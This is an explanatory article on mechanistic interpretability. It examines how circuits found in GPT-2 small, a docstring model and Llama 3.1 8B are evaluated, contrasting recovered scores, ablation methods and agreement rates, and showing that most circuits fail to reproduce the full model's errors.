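GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Wang and colleagues traced the name-prediction task to 26 of them. Their circuit consists of heads rather than neurons, and the MLP layers keep running.

Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads counteract the name movers, and some backup heads take over if a researcher disables the name movers. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads together carry out a simple rule: list the names, delete any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

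The circuit was tested by replacing the output of every other head with its average over prompts that had the same template but three different names. This preserves the grammar but removes the repeated name that identifies the answer. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other one.

Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. That definition doesn't cover what the circuit does when the model is wrong. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. The rule that Wang and colleagues describe never fails on prompts of this form, so a circuit that followed it exactly would reproduce none of the model's mistakes.

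### Correct agreement and error agreement

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a study from September 2026, measured how often circuits reproduce those mistakes. It splits the agreement rate in two. With m(x) for the full model's answer, r(x) for the circuit's and y for the correct one:

correct agreement = share of inputs with r(x) = m(x), among those where m(x) = y

error agreement = share of inputs with r(x) = m(x), among those where m(x) ≠ y

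Error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. With two candidate names, any error the circuit makes on these inputs matches the model's, but with more candidates the circuit can give a different wrong answer. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a multiple-choice test, and on those questions the circuit gives the right answer to 40, the model's wrong answer to 35 and some other wrong answer to 25. The circuit is wrong on 60 of them, but its error agreement is 35%. The study recommends reporting both figures, because a circuit that corrects the model's errors has a different fault from one that makes errors of its own.

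For the name task, the researchers generated 100,000 test prompts from 15 sentence templates and compared only the scores of the two names in each prompt. The model was wrong on 884 prompts. The researchers ran the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right, then weighted the results to match the shares of right and wrong answers in the full set.

The tests covered the 26 heads and three circuits found by automated methods, each circuit being a set of connections between components. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the model's output probabilities. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on every connection and closes as many gates as it can. All three methods searched for circuits that match the model's output probabilities,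 whether or not the model was right. If these circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors, the reason can't be that the search rewarded only correct answers.

The table gives the results under mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong.

| Predictor | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
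|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always the right name | none | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Every circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers and fewer than half of its wrong ones. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the most errors and is also by far the largest. It keeps about a fifth of the 32,491 connections that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts in GPT-2 small, yet still misses most of the errors.

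In this study, which subtracts an empty circuit's score before taking the ratio, the published circuit had a recovered score of 0.956. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that this score depends heavily on the ablation method. Edge Pruning had the highest recovered score, 1.486, and the lowest error agreement. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does on average, which helps explain why such a circuit gives the right name on most of the model's errors.

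The researchers repeated the test with two other ablation methods. Resampling takes the replacement activations from another prompt, and optimal ablation uses constants trained to bring the circuit's output close to the model's. Across all twelve combinations of circuit and method, error agreement ranged from 8.1% to 51.4%, and correct agreement was at least 91%. Resampling raised the published circuit's error agreement to 40.6% but lowered its correct agreement to 91.2%. Part of the improvement on errors may therefore have come from the circuit becoming less reliable in general.

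### A docstring circuit with no gap

One circuit for a different task reproduced errors slightly better than successes. The task is to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation, given 14 candidate names. The model is a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, and it was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak found the original circuit for this task and reported in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023) that it recovers at most half of the model's performance.

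Under mean ablation, the study's eight-head version of that circuit had 77.1% correct agreement and 35.8% error agreement. A circuit of 500 connections from EAP-IG had 65.6% correct agreement and 69.4% error agreement. Its error agreement was only 3.8 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.9 to 5.7 points, excludes zero.

This shows that a circuit can reproduce errors as well as successes, but not that a small gap makes it a good copy. This circuit agrees with the model on about 67% of prompts overall, compared with 64.6% for a predictor that always names the correct argument. Under optimal ablation, the same 500 connections had 89.9% correct agreement and 60.0% error agreement. The gap was larger, at about 30 points, but overall agreement was about 79%. A gap can close because correct agreement falls, so it needs to be read alongside both rates.

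### How the overall rate hides the errors

On the name task, the overall rate contains almost no information about errors, because the model makes so few. If ε is the share of inputs the model gets wrong, then

overall agreement = (1 − ε) × correct agreement + ε × error agreement

Here ε is 884 in 100,000, or 0.00884. The published circuit's overall agreement with the model is therefore 0.99116 × 0.995 + 0.00884 × 0.152, or about 0.988. The simple rule of deleting repeated names always gives the right name, so it reproduces none of the model's 884 errors but agrees with the model on every other prompt, or 99.1% of the time. This is a higher rate of agreement with GPT-2 small than any of the four circuits achieves under mean ablation.

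Reproducing all of the model's errors would add at most 0.88 points to a circuit's overall agreement rate. Ranking by overall agreement would therefore put the published circuit slightly above the EAP-IG circuit, even though the EAP-IG circuit reproduces almost three times as many errors.

Out of 100,000 prompts, the published circuit disagrees with the model on about 500 that the model gets right and about 750 that the model gets wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit is right on those 750. Its accuracy is therefore about 99.4%, slightly higher than the 99.1% of the model it is supposed to explain.

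The circuit does carry some information about the model's errors. It gives the wrong name on 0.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those the model gets wrong, so it is about 30 times as likely to fail where the model fails as where it succeeds. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies, is about 0.17. That is well above 0, the value for chance agreement, but far from 1, the value for perfect agreement.

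A small test set makes the problem worse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports that a version of the published circuit with 963 connections agrees with the model 99.00% of the time, measured on 100 prompts. At an error rate of 0.88%, 100 prompts contain about one model error on average and have a 41% chance of containing none.

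The number of errors also depends on which answers are allowed. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 prompts of this kind freely and counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. The model was correct on 79.7% of the prompts. Under that scoring, a predictor that always gave the right name would agree with the model about 80% of the time instead of 99%. But some of the extra failures may be words that aren't names, which wouldn't show up when comparing only two names.

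### Too few errors to learn from?

The search methods may have missed the errors because there were so few in the discovery set for the name task, where the model was wrong on only 135 of 13,000 prompts. In other work, researchers remove such prompts on purpose. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits that detect arithmetic mistakes and kept only prompts that the language models had judged correctly. The circuit-discovery baseline in *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models make errors with brackets, also leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong.

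*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested this explanation with Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model was wrong on 430 of the 1,119 questions used for discovery, or 38.4%. On the test questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The gap also appeared at most other circuit sizes, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain it.

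The overall agreement rate is more informative on this task than on the name task because Gemma gets more questions wrong, 237 of the 586 in the test set. The circuit agrees with Gemma on about 70% of the test questions, compared with about 60% for a predictor that always gives the correct letter.

In a separate experiment on the name task, the researchers gave errors half of the total weight during ACDC's search. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, this means reproducing about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts but losing about 7,600 correct answers. Using a discovery set of 500 errors and 500 successes had a similar effect, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

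### Are the errors just close calls?

As with the compressed language models, wrong answers may change more easily only because their margins tend to be small. If so, right answers with equally small margins would change just as easily.

To check this, the researchers paired each error with a different correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's on the model's score scale. If fragility were the whole explanation, the circuits would reproduce the errors and their paired correct answers equally often.

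On several of the science-question tests, matching removed much of the gap. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all the model's right answers on ARC-Challenge and 54.9% of its errors. Among right answers with matched margins, the figure dropped to 46.7%, so the circuit was better at reproducing errors than equally close right answers. But with Gemma on ARC-Easy, circuits that kept 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections still had gaps of 15 to 21 points.

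The name task had matches for 805 of the 884 errors, and all twelve gaps shrank but remained positive. The smallest was 21.6 points, for EAP-IG under resampling. The published circuit under mean ablation hardly changed:

| Published circuit, mean ablation | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 points |
| Prompts with matched margins | 94.9% | 14.8% | 80.1 points |

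Ablation changed about 5% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, even though the margins were the same. Random disturbance would have pushed answers with small margins in both directions. The published circuit consistently pushes the output towards the right name, and small margins don't explain this.

### How ablation can correct a model

The ablation itself may be one source of this push. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a clear example on harder prompts. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice and a rule that deletes repeated names would leave no name to output. The full model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, with an average logit difference of 2.12. The 26-head circuit preferred it almost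 every time, with a difference of 2.72. When the receiver's name occurred three times, the model's difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.17.

The circuit did better because ablation had removed the misleading evidence. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information about both names. In the published circuit, the only remaining path into those heads comes from the second mention of the giver, so they can signal only that the giver's name is a repeat, which always leads to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues didn't see this effect on the ordinary prompts, where only one name is repeated, so it doesn't directly explain the 884 errors. But it shows that a circuit can be more accurate than its model for a reason unrelated to how the model works.

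Small circuits also corrected a model's errors on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used only prompts on which the model gave the biased, wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the correct answer, but the biased answer came back as the circuits grew. The components that favour the right answer may have entered the circuits before those that override them, though the study did not trace individual components.

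Geng and colleagues tested more generally whether altered inputs distort the evaluation of circuits. They looked for cases in which a standard faithfulness score, based on output probabilities, ranked two circuits of equal size in the wrong order, placing the one that agreed less with the full model higher. They selected 100 such cases from 14 tasks and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96 cases. This supports the idea that a circuit's output depends partly on the signals that replace those from the rest of the model. The result provides little evidence about errors in particular, because their measure of agreement doesn't separate successes from errors.

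### Restoring the missing errors

If the errors disappear because the circuit lacks some of the model's inputs, adding the right inputs should bring them back. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tried this with the published circuit, considering 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one position in the prompt. At every step, the search used gradients to pick promising additions, then ran the enlarged circuits to measure the additions' effects. It rewarded error agreement and penalised both size and any drop in correct agreement of more than half a point.

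The final version of the repaired circuit has 63 additions to the original's 26 heads at specified positions, so it is more than three times as large. The researchers tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Circuit, mean ablation | Errors reproduced | Error agreement | Correct agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 32 of 225 | 14.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
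| Repaired | 169 of 225 | 75.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% |

The repaired circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, a net gain of 31 matches in 26,000. Overall agreement rose by about 0.1 point, while error agreement rose by 61 points. Both circuits still agree with the model less often overall than a predictor that always gives the right name, which would reach 99.1% on these prompts. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would have little reason to think the repair had helped.

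The study includes controls for two simpler explanations of the improvement. The first is that the repaired circuit might just favour the repeated name more often. To test this, the researchers added a constant to the repeated name's score in the otherwise unchanged published circuit. They chose the constant on other prompts so that correct agreement would fall to about the same level as in the repaired circuit. On the test prompts, correct agreement was 98.93% for both, but the constant raised error agreement only to 20.4%. The repaired circuit therefore predicts which prompts the model gets wrong much better than a general bias towards the repeated name does.

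Size alone accounts for only part of the gain. A circuit that contained the whole model would reproduce every error, so a larger circuit might do better whichever components were added. But random extensions with the same structure had error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, and none came close to 75.1%.

The improvement also held under resampling ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. This is useful evidence because the search had used only mean ablation. The loss in correct agreement was less stable. On another 5,200 prompts, it was 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

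### What the published circuit left out

The researchers then studied the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out what the added heads contribute. An attention head compares a query, which represents the information to look for, with a key at each earlier position, which represents the information available there. This comparison determines where the head takes information from. The added heads changed both the queries and the keys of the name mover heads.

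The larger effect comes from the object in the sentence. For example, given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads bring in information from the word "bone", which changes the signal from the S-inhibition heads. That signal normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name, but here it changes their queries so that they copy "Courtney".

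When the researchers put only this altered signal into the published circuit, the circuit made the same error as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced only the information from the object with information from the word "snack", which restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the inhibition signal, though some of its influence must come through other parts of the model. The researchers didn't identify which property of a bone matters.

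In the other omitted computation, five heads in the first layer change the key at the position where the receiver's name occurs. As a result, the name movers retrieve the right name less strongly, and the heads that work against them retrieve it more strongly. Putting only these altered keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Altering the keys at the other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 errors can come from either change alone.

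These traces cover only errors that the repair had recovered. Another 56 of the 225 errors remain unexplained and may have other causes.

Two separate studies also suggest that the object matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched a million combinations of prompts and replacement prompts for those on which the circuit's output probabilities differed most from the model's. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

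In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They found an internal feature that responded to the word "keys" and was strongly associated with failure, but removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. The effect of the object named in the prompt was stable across five sets of prompts, while the feature most closely associated with failure changed from set to set. They counted any word other than the right name as a failure, so these failures aren't the same errors that the repaired circuit reproduces.

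### Necessary but not sufficient

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* concludes that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's exact errors, but that reproducing them isn't sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the claim being made about the circuit. A failure to reproduce errors on 0.9% of prompts doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' claim that 26 heads complete the bulk of the task. But it counts against the broader claim that these heads account for what GPT-2 small does on such prompts, because on most of the errors the heads give the opposite answer to the model's.

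Error agreement can rise without any improvement in the circuit, which is strong evidence that the test isn't sufficient. In one experiment on ARC-Challenge, researchers took a circuit with 2% of the connections in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model, and added a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%, although the circuit's connections hadn't changed. Much of the original shortfall came from a bias toward certain letters. A badly placed threshold can similarly hide the information in a set of neurons.

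The name task gave a similar result when the researchers took the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. Error agreement rose, but adding a constant to the repeated name's score reproduced at least as many errors, with about the same loss of right answers. The rise was therefore not evidence that the circuit had captured the cause of the errors. The evidence for the repaired circuit comes from the controls and from the experiments with objects and keys, in which changing particular signals changed the answers.

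## A few hundred neurons that choose singular or plural verbs in Llama

GPT-2's name-prediction circuit consists of whole attention heads. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of single neurons in a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When they kept about 200 neurons and ablated the rest, the model still preferred "The parents are" to "The parents is" almost as strongly as usual. Their scores measure the strength of that preference, not how often the circuit and the full model choose the same verb, and the two measures can give different results.

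### The verb-number task

Each prompt stops just before a verb, and the model has to predict either the singular or the plural form. The prompts follow four sentence patterns from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Linguists call the match between a subject and its verb "agreement", which is unrelated to the agreement rate, so "verb number" is a clearer name for the task.

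| Pattern | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The third pattern is the hardest to fake. The nearest noun is "managers", which is plural, but the verb has to match "athlete".

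Every prompt has a counterpart that switches the relevant noun between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them. They scored each prompt by the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one.

### Choosing 200 neurons from two million candidates

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions in the prompt as two separate candidates, so a five-word prompt offers more than two million. Ablating them one at a time would take far too long. Instead, they estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, which gives the slope of the logit difference as the neuron's activation changes:

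score of neuron v = average of [(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v]

Here x is the prompt, x′ is its counterpart, v(x) is the neuron's activation and m is the logit difference. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

A slope measured at one point can misestimate a neuron's effect, because that effect rarely follows a straight line. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations (ten in this study). Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP calculates the slopes while holding fixed the parts that make the network nonlinear, such as the attention patterns and normalisation factors. This simplification is used only to rank the neurons, and the tests are run on the original model.

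The circuit consists of the k neurons with the largest scores. Some neurons in one 500-neuron circuit for the prepositional pattern had negative scores, so a circuit can include neurons that push towards the wrong verb as well as neurons that push towards the right one. In that circuit, neurons in the middle layers tended to respond to the number of the subject, and neurons in the last few layers to the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, appeared in the circuit at three positions, so a circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

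### What the other parts of the model still do

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every MLP neuron outside it to its average activation and ran the model to the end. All 1,024 of Llama's attention heads kept running. The test of the name-prediction circuit did the reverse, removing attention heads and leaving the MLP layers alone.

The result therefore supports the claim that about 200 neurons are enough when the whole attention system is intact. The neurons don't do the task by themselves, since only attention can carry information from "secretaries" to the position where the model predicts the verb.

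Earlier neuron circuits for verb number were much larger. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the score in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 50,000 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Part of the difference is that they counted the dimensions of each layer's output as neurons, and each of these dimensions mixes many MLP neurons. When Arora and colleagues counted MLP neurons before the output projection mixes them, circuits in Llama became about 100 times smaller, even with the older ranking method.

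The two studies may also differ in what they ablate. Marks and colleagues evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early layers mostly process specific words and the test prompts contained different words from the discovery prompts. Arora and colleagues build on the same code but don't mention this exclusion when describing their evaluation. If they applied it, the early neurons would also keep running without being counted.

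A small number of neurons can still be connected in complicated ways. In a further test, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them. They had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to recover a little over 80% of the score.

### Recovered score and completeness

Arora and colleagues report two numbers for each circuit. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, C̄ for the model with only the circuit's neurons ablated, and ∅ for the model with every MLP neuron ablated. If m is the average logit difference, then:

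recovered score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a recovered score of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a high value means that the circuit is incomplete. The model still assigns a higher probability to the correct verb than to the incorrect one after the circuit is removed.

With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, both numbers were close to ideal on average across the four patterns. The completeness result is in some ways more impressive, because ablating 200 neurons leaves almost all of the model intact, while ablating two million candidates changes it so much that its behaviour may be hard to interpret. Ablating the 200 still removed nearly all of the average preference, which suggests that the other neurons can't easily replace them. It doesn't rule out a separate set of neurons that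 could do the task under some other ablation.

Neither number measures how often the circuit and the full model choose the same verb. Suppose m(∅) is zero and the full model's logit difference is 2 on each of four prompts, so it chooses the right verb every time. If the circuit's differences are 5, 3, 1 and −1, their average is also 2 and the recovered score is a perfect 1.0. But the circuit chooses the wrong verb on the fourth prompt, so it agrees with the model on three of the four prompts.

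The table gives more extreme cases with the same full model.

| Circuit's logit differences | Average | Recovered score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5, 3, 1, −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 11, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% |

For a choice between two verbs, the agreement rate depends only on the signs of the logit differences, while the recovered score depends on their average. One very strong preference can therefore make up for three wrong answers in the recovered score. A circuit with almost no preference can still choose the same verb as the model every time.

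Completeness has the same weakness. Suppose the differences after removing the circuit are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Their average is 0, so the completeness score is a perfect 0, even though the damaged model still makes the same choice as the intact one on three of the four prompts.

These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Arora and colleagues' circuits are this erratic. Both scores are close to ideal, so it would be surprising if the circuit and the model often chose different verbs. But the published scores for verb number don't show how often the two choices match.

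### What 40 test pairs could establish

Anyone with the circuits could calculate the agreement rate by comparing the signs of the same logit differences. Each pattern has only 40 held-out pairs, which would limit what anyone could conclude from the rate.

If a circuit chose the same verb as Llama on all 40 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true disagreement rate would still be 7.2%. If it matched on 38, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 83% to 99%. Pooling the four patterns would give 160 prompts, but each pattern has its own circuit, so the pooled rate would describe the method rather than any one set of neurons.

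Forty prompts would be enough to expose a circuit that often chooses a different verb from the full model, but they would provide very little evidence about whether the two make the same errors. If Llama chose the wrong verb on 2% of prompts, a set of 40 would have a 45% chance of containing no errors.

Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons using the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, whichever verb Llama prefers. On a prompt that Llama gets wrong, a circuit that switches to the right verb would raise the recovered score, so Llama's errors are worth checking. The automated searches on the name task failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, even though they tried to match its output probabilities.

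### Zero, mean and resample ablation

All of these scores depend on the values that replace the missing activations. Take a neuron outside the circuit whose activation is 3 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular. The researcher runs the circuit on a prompt with a plural subject and has three common choices:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the neuron contributes |
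| Mean | 2 | Only the part that depends on the subject's number |
| Resample, from the singular counterpart | 1 | The plural signal, which it replaces with a singular one |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be a value the neuron never normally takes, and later layers may rely on its usual level of activity. Mean ablation keeps that level by replacing the activation with its average. Marks and colleagues calculated a separate average for each position in the sentence, so an ablated neuron at the verb's position kept the value typical of that position. Resample ablation uses activations from another prompt, which are realistic but can introduce evidence for a different answer.

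Miller and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, it answered correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the whole model was resample-ablated, it answered correctly 0% of the time, because the replacement prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport.

The same effect changes the meaning of a recovered score. Suppose the full model's average logit difference is 2, and resampling everything from the counterpart turns it into −2. The recovered score is then (m(C) + 2) / 4, where m(C) is the circuit's average logit difference. A circuit with an average difference of −0.4 would give the wrong verb the higher logit on average but still score 0.4. With a baseline of zero, the same circuit would score −0.2.

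Miller and colleagues also studied a small model that they knew exactly because a compiler had written its weights. In this model, the ablation method even changed which connections belonged in the circuit. One connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needed this connection under zero ablation, which destroyed that information, but not under resampling, which put the same information back. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, because zero ablation also requires the circuit to supply whatever stays constant across the prompts.

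### How far one circuit's score can move

The strongest evidence that these choices matter comes from the GPT-2 name-prediction circuit, which was originally reported to recover 87% of the full model's score. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated it in 2024, changing one decision at a time: whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to replace the ablated activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether to treat positions in the sentence separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

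Ablating single connections at specified positions, described in the paper as the method closest to the original circuit hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than second.

The percentages also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages. This can happen because a prompt on which the model's difference is close to zero can produce a very large ratio. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or 98%. The ratios on the separate prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%.

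This partly explains why some prompts in Miller and colleagues' tests had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit with a good average could still match the full model poorly on many individual prompts.

Later studies have followed some of this advice. Marks et al. and Arora et al. both subtract the fully ablated model's score, so a score of zero means "no better than ablating everything". When Arora et al. repeated part of their comparison with zero ablation, MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. This supports their ranking of methods, though each circuit's score can change even if the ranking doesn't.

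Both studies still average before dividing, and so does *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which examines models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. It tests how one such model, ESM-3, fills a gap in a segment that occurs twice in the protein. About 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer of the circuit recovered almost all of the circuit's performance. This test is stricter than the one on Llama in one respect, because it also ablated the attention heads outside the circuit.

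It is less strict in another respect. When the two copies of the segment differed slightly, ESM-3 filled the gap correctly in 79% of cases, and Pomerants and colleagues analysed only those. Their scores therefore can't show whether the neurons that account for the model's correct answers also account for its errors.

### Other ways to score a circuit

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single recovered score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, replaces it with two measures. Both start from a series of circuits of increasing size, where Cₖ contains a proportion k of the model's connections:

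CPR = ∫₀¹ recovered score(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − recovered score(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is the average recovered score over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance of that score from 1, and lower is better. If half the sizes had a recovered score of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, CPR would be 1.0 and CMD would be 0.5. The name-task circuit with a recovered score of 1.486 would do well on CPR and badly on CMD.

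CPR is suited to finding the components that perform a task best, and CMD to finding a faithful copy of the model. Arora and colleagues used CMD to compare methods for finding circuits of whole heads and MLP layers in Llama. Over five tasks, random circuits averaged 0.74, while RelP and an older gradient method both averaged 0.08.

But CMD averages over the prompts before measuring the distance from 1. A circuit with logit differences of 5, 3, 1 and −1 has a recovered score of exactly 1, so it would count as perfect under CMD at that size.

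The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues looks at each input separately. If Δ(x) is the circuit's score on input x minus the model's, the test asks whether

|P(Δ(x) > 0) − ½| < ε

With ε set to 0.1, the circuit should outscore the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The name-prediction circuit did so on 24%, and the other three circuits that researchers had found in trained models did so on 3% to 10%. The test showed a consistent weakness in circuits that had looked good on average.

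The test can also be too lenient, since the circuit with differences of 5, 3, 1 and −1 would pass. Passing is even easier with small samples, because the test assumes equivalence until the data contradict it. With 40 inputs and the usual 5% threshold, a circuit could outscore the model on anywhere from 11 to 29 of them and still pass. An exact copy causes a different problem, since it never outscores the model. Shi and colleagues had two such circuits and had to count them as equivalent without applying the test.

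uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso concentrate on the worst cases. For each input they calculate the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's:

KL = Σ P_model(answer) × log [P_model(answer) / P_circuit(answer)]

The divergence is zero only when the two give every answer the same probability. The million cases for each task came from pairing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. On the name task, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. On the task of completing a year so that it falls after a given one, the average was 2.09 and the largest was 5.31.

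The worst cases can reveal a problem that the average hides, but the cause isn't always clear. Seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit used the same replacement prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit tended to output "file" even though the word was not in the prompt it was supposed to complete. Other parts of the model may normally prevent this, or the replacement may have introduced a misleading signal.

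Finding bad cases also takes more data than estimating an average. A researcher needs 59 independent inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. With 40, the chance is 87%.

The table compares the measures on two invented circuits. The full model's logit differences are again all 2. The table uses differences in score instead of KL divergence because KL divergence would require the probability of every answer.

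| Measure | Circuit A: 5, 3, 1, −1 | Circuit B: 4, 4, 4, 4 | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1, as in CMD | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Share of inputs on which the circuit outscores the model | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Average distance from the model, per input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest distance on one input | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The average distance per input shows that Circuit A differs from the full model, which the recovered score and CMD do not show. Shi and colleagues use a distance of this kind as their basic measure of faithfulness. But this distance is the same for both circuits, even though Circuit A changes an answer and Circuit B only exaggerates the model's preference. The agreement rate is lower for Circuit A than for Circuit B, but it is the same for Circuit B as for an exact copy of the model.

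### What matching answers would miss

Circuit B shows why the agreement rate should not replace continuous scores. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a circuit that gives its top answer far too much or far too little probability would produce different text from the full model, even if their top answers always matched.

In the ten year-completion cases where uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the largest divergence, the circuit's top answer always matched the model's. Many of these prompts gave a starting year late in the century, such as 94, which leaves only a few possible endings. The replacement prompt gave 01, which allows almost any. The circuit probably spread its probability over many endings to which the model gave almost no probability. Counting matching answers would have scored all ten cases as successes.

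Continuous scores such as the logit difference are also more useful for finding neurons, because they respond to every small change in an activation, so their slopes can be used to rank neurons. The agreement rate can't be used this way because its slope is zero nearly everywhere, since a tiny change in one activation almost never changes the top answer.

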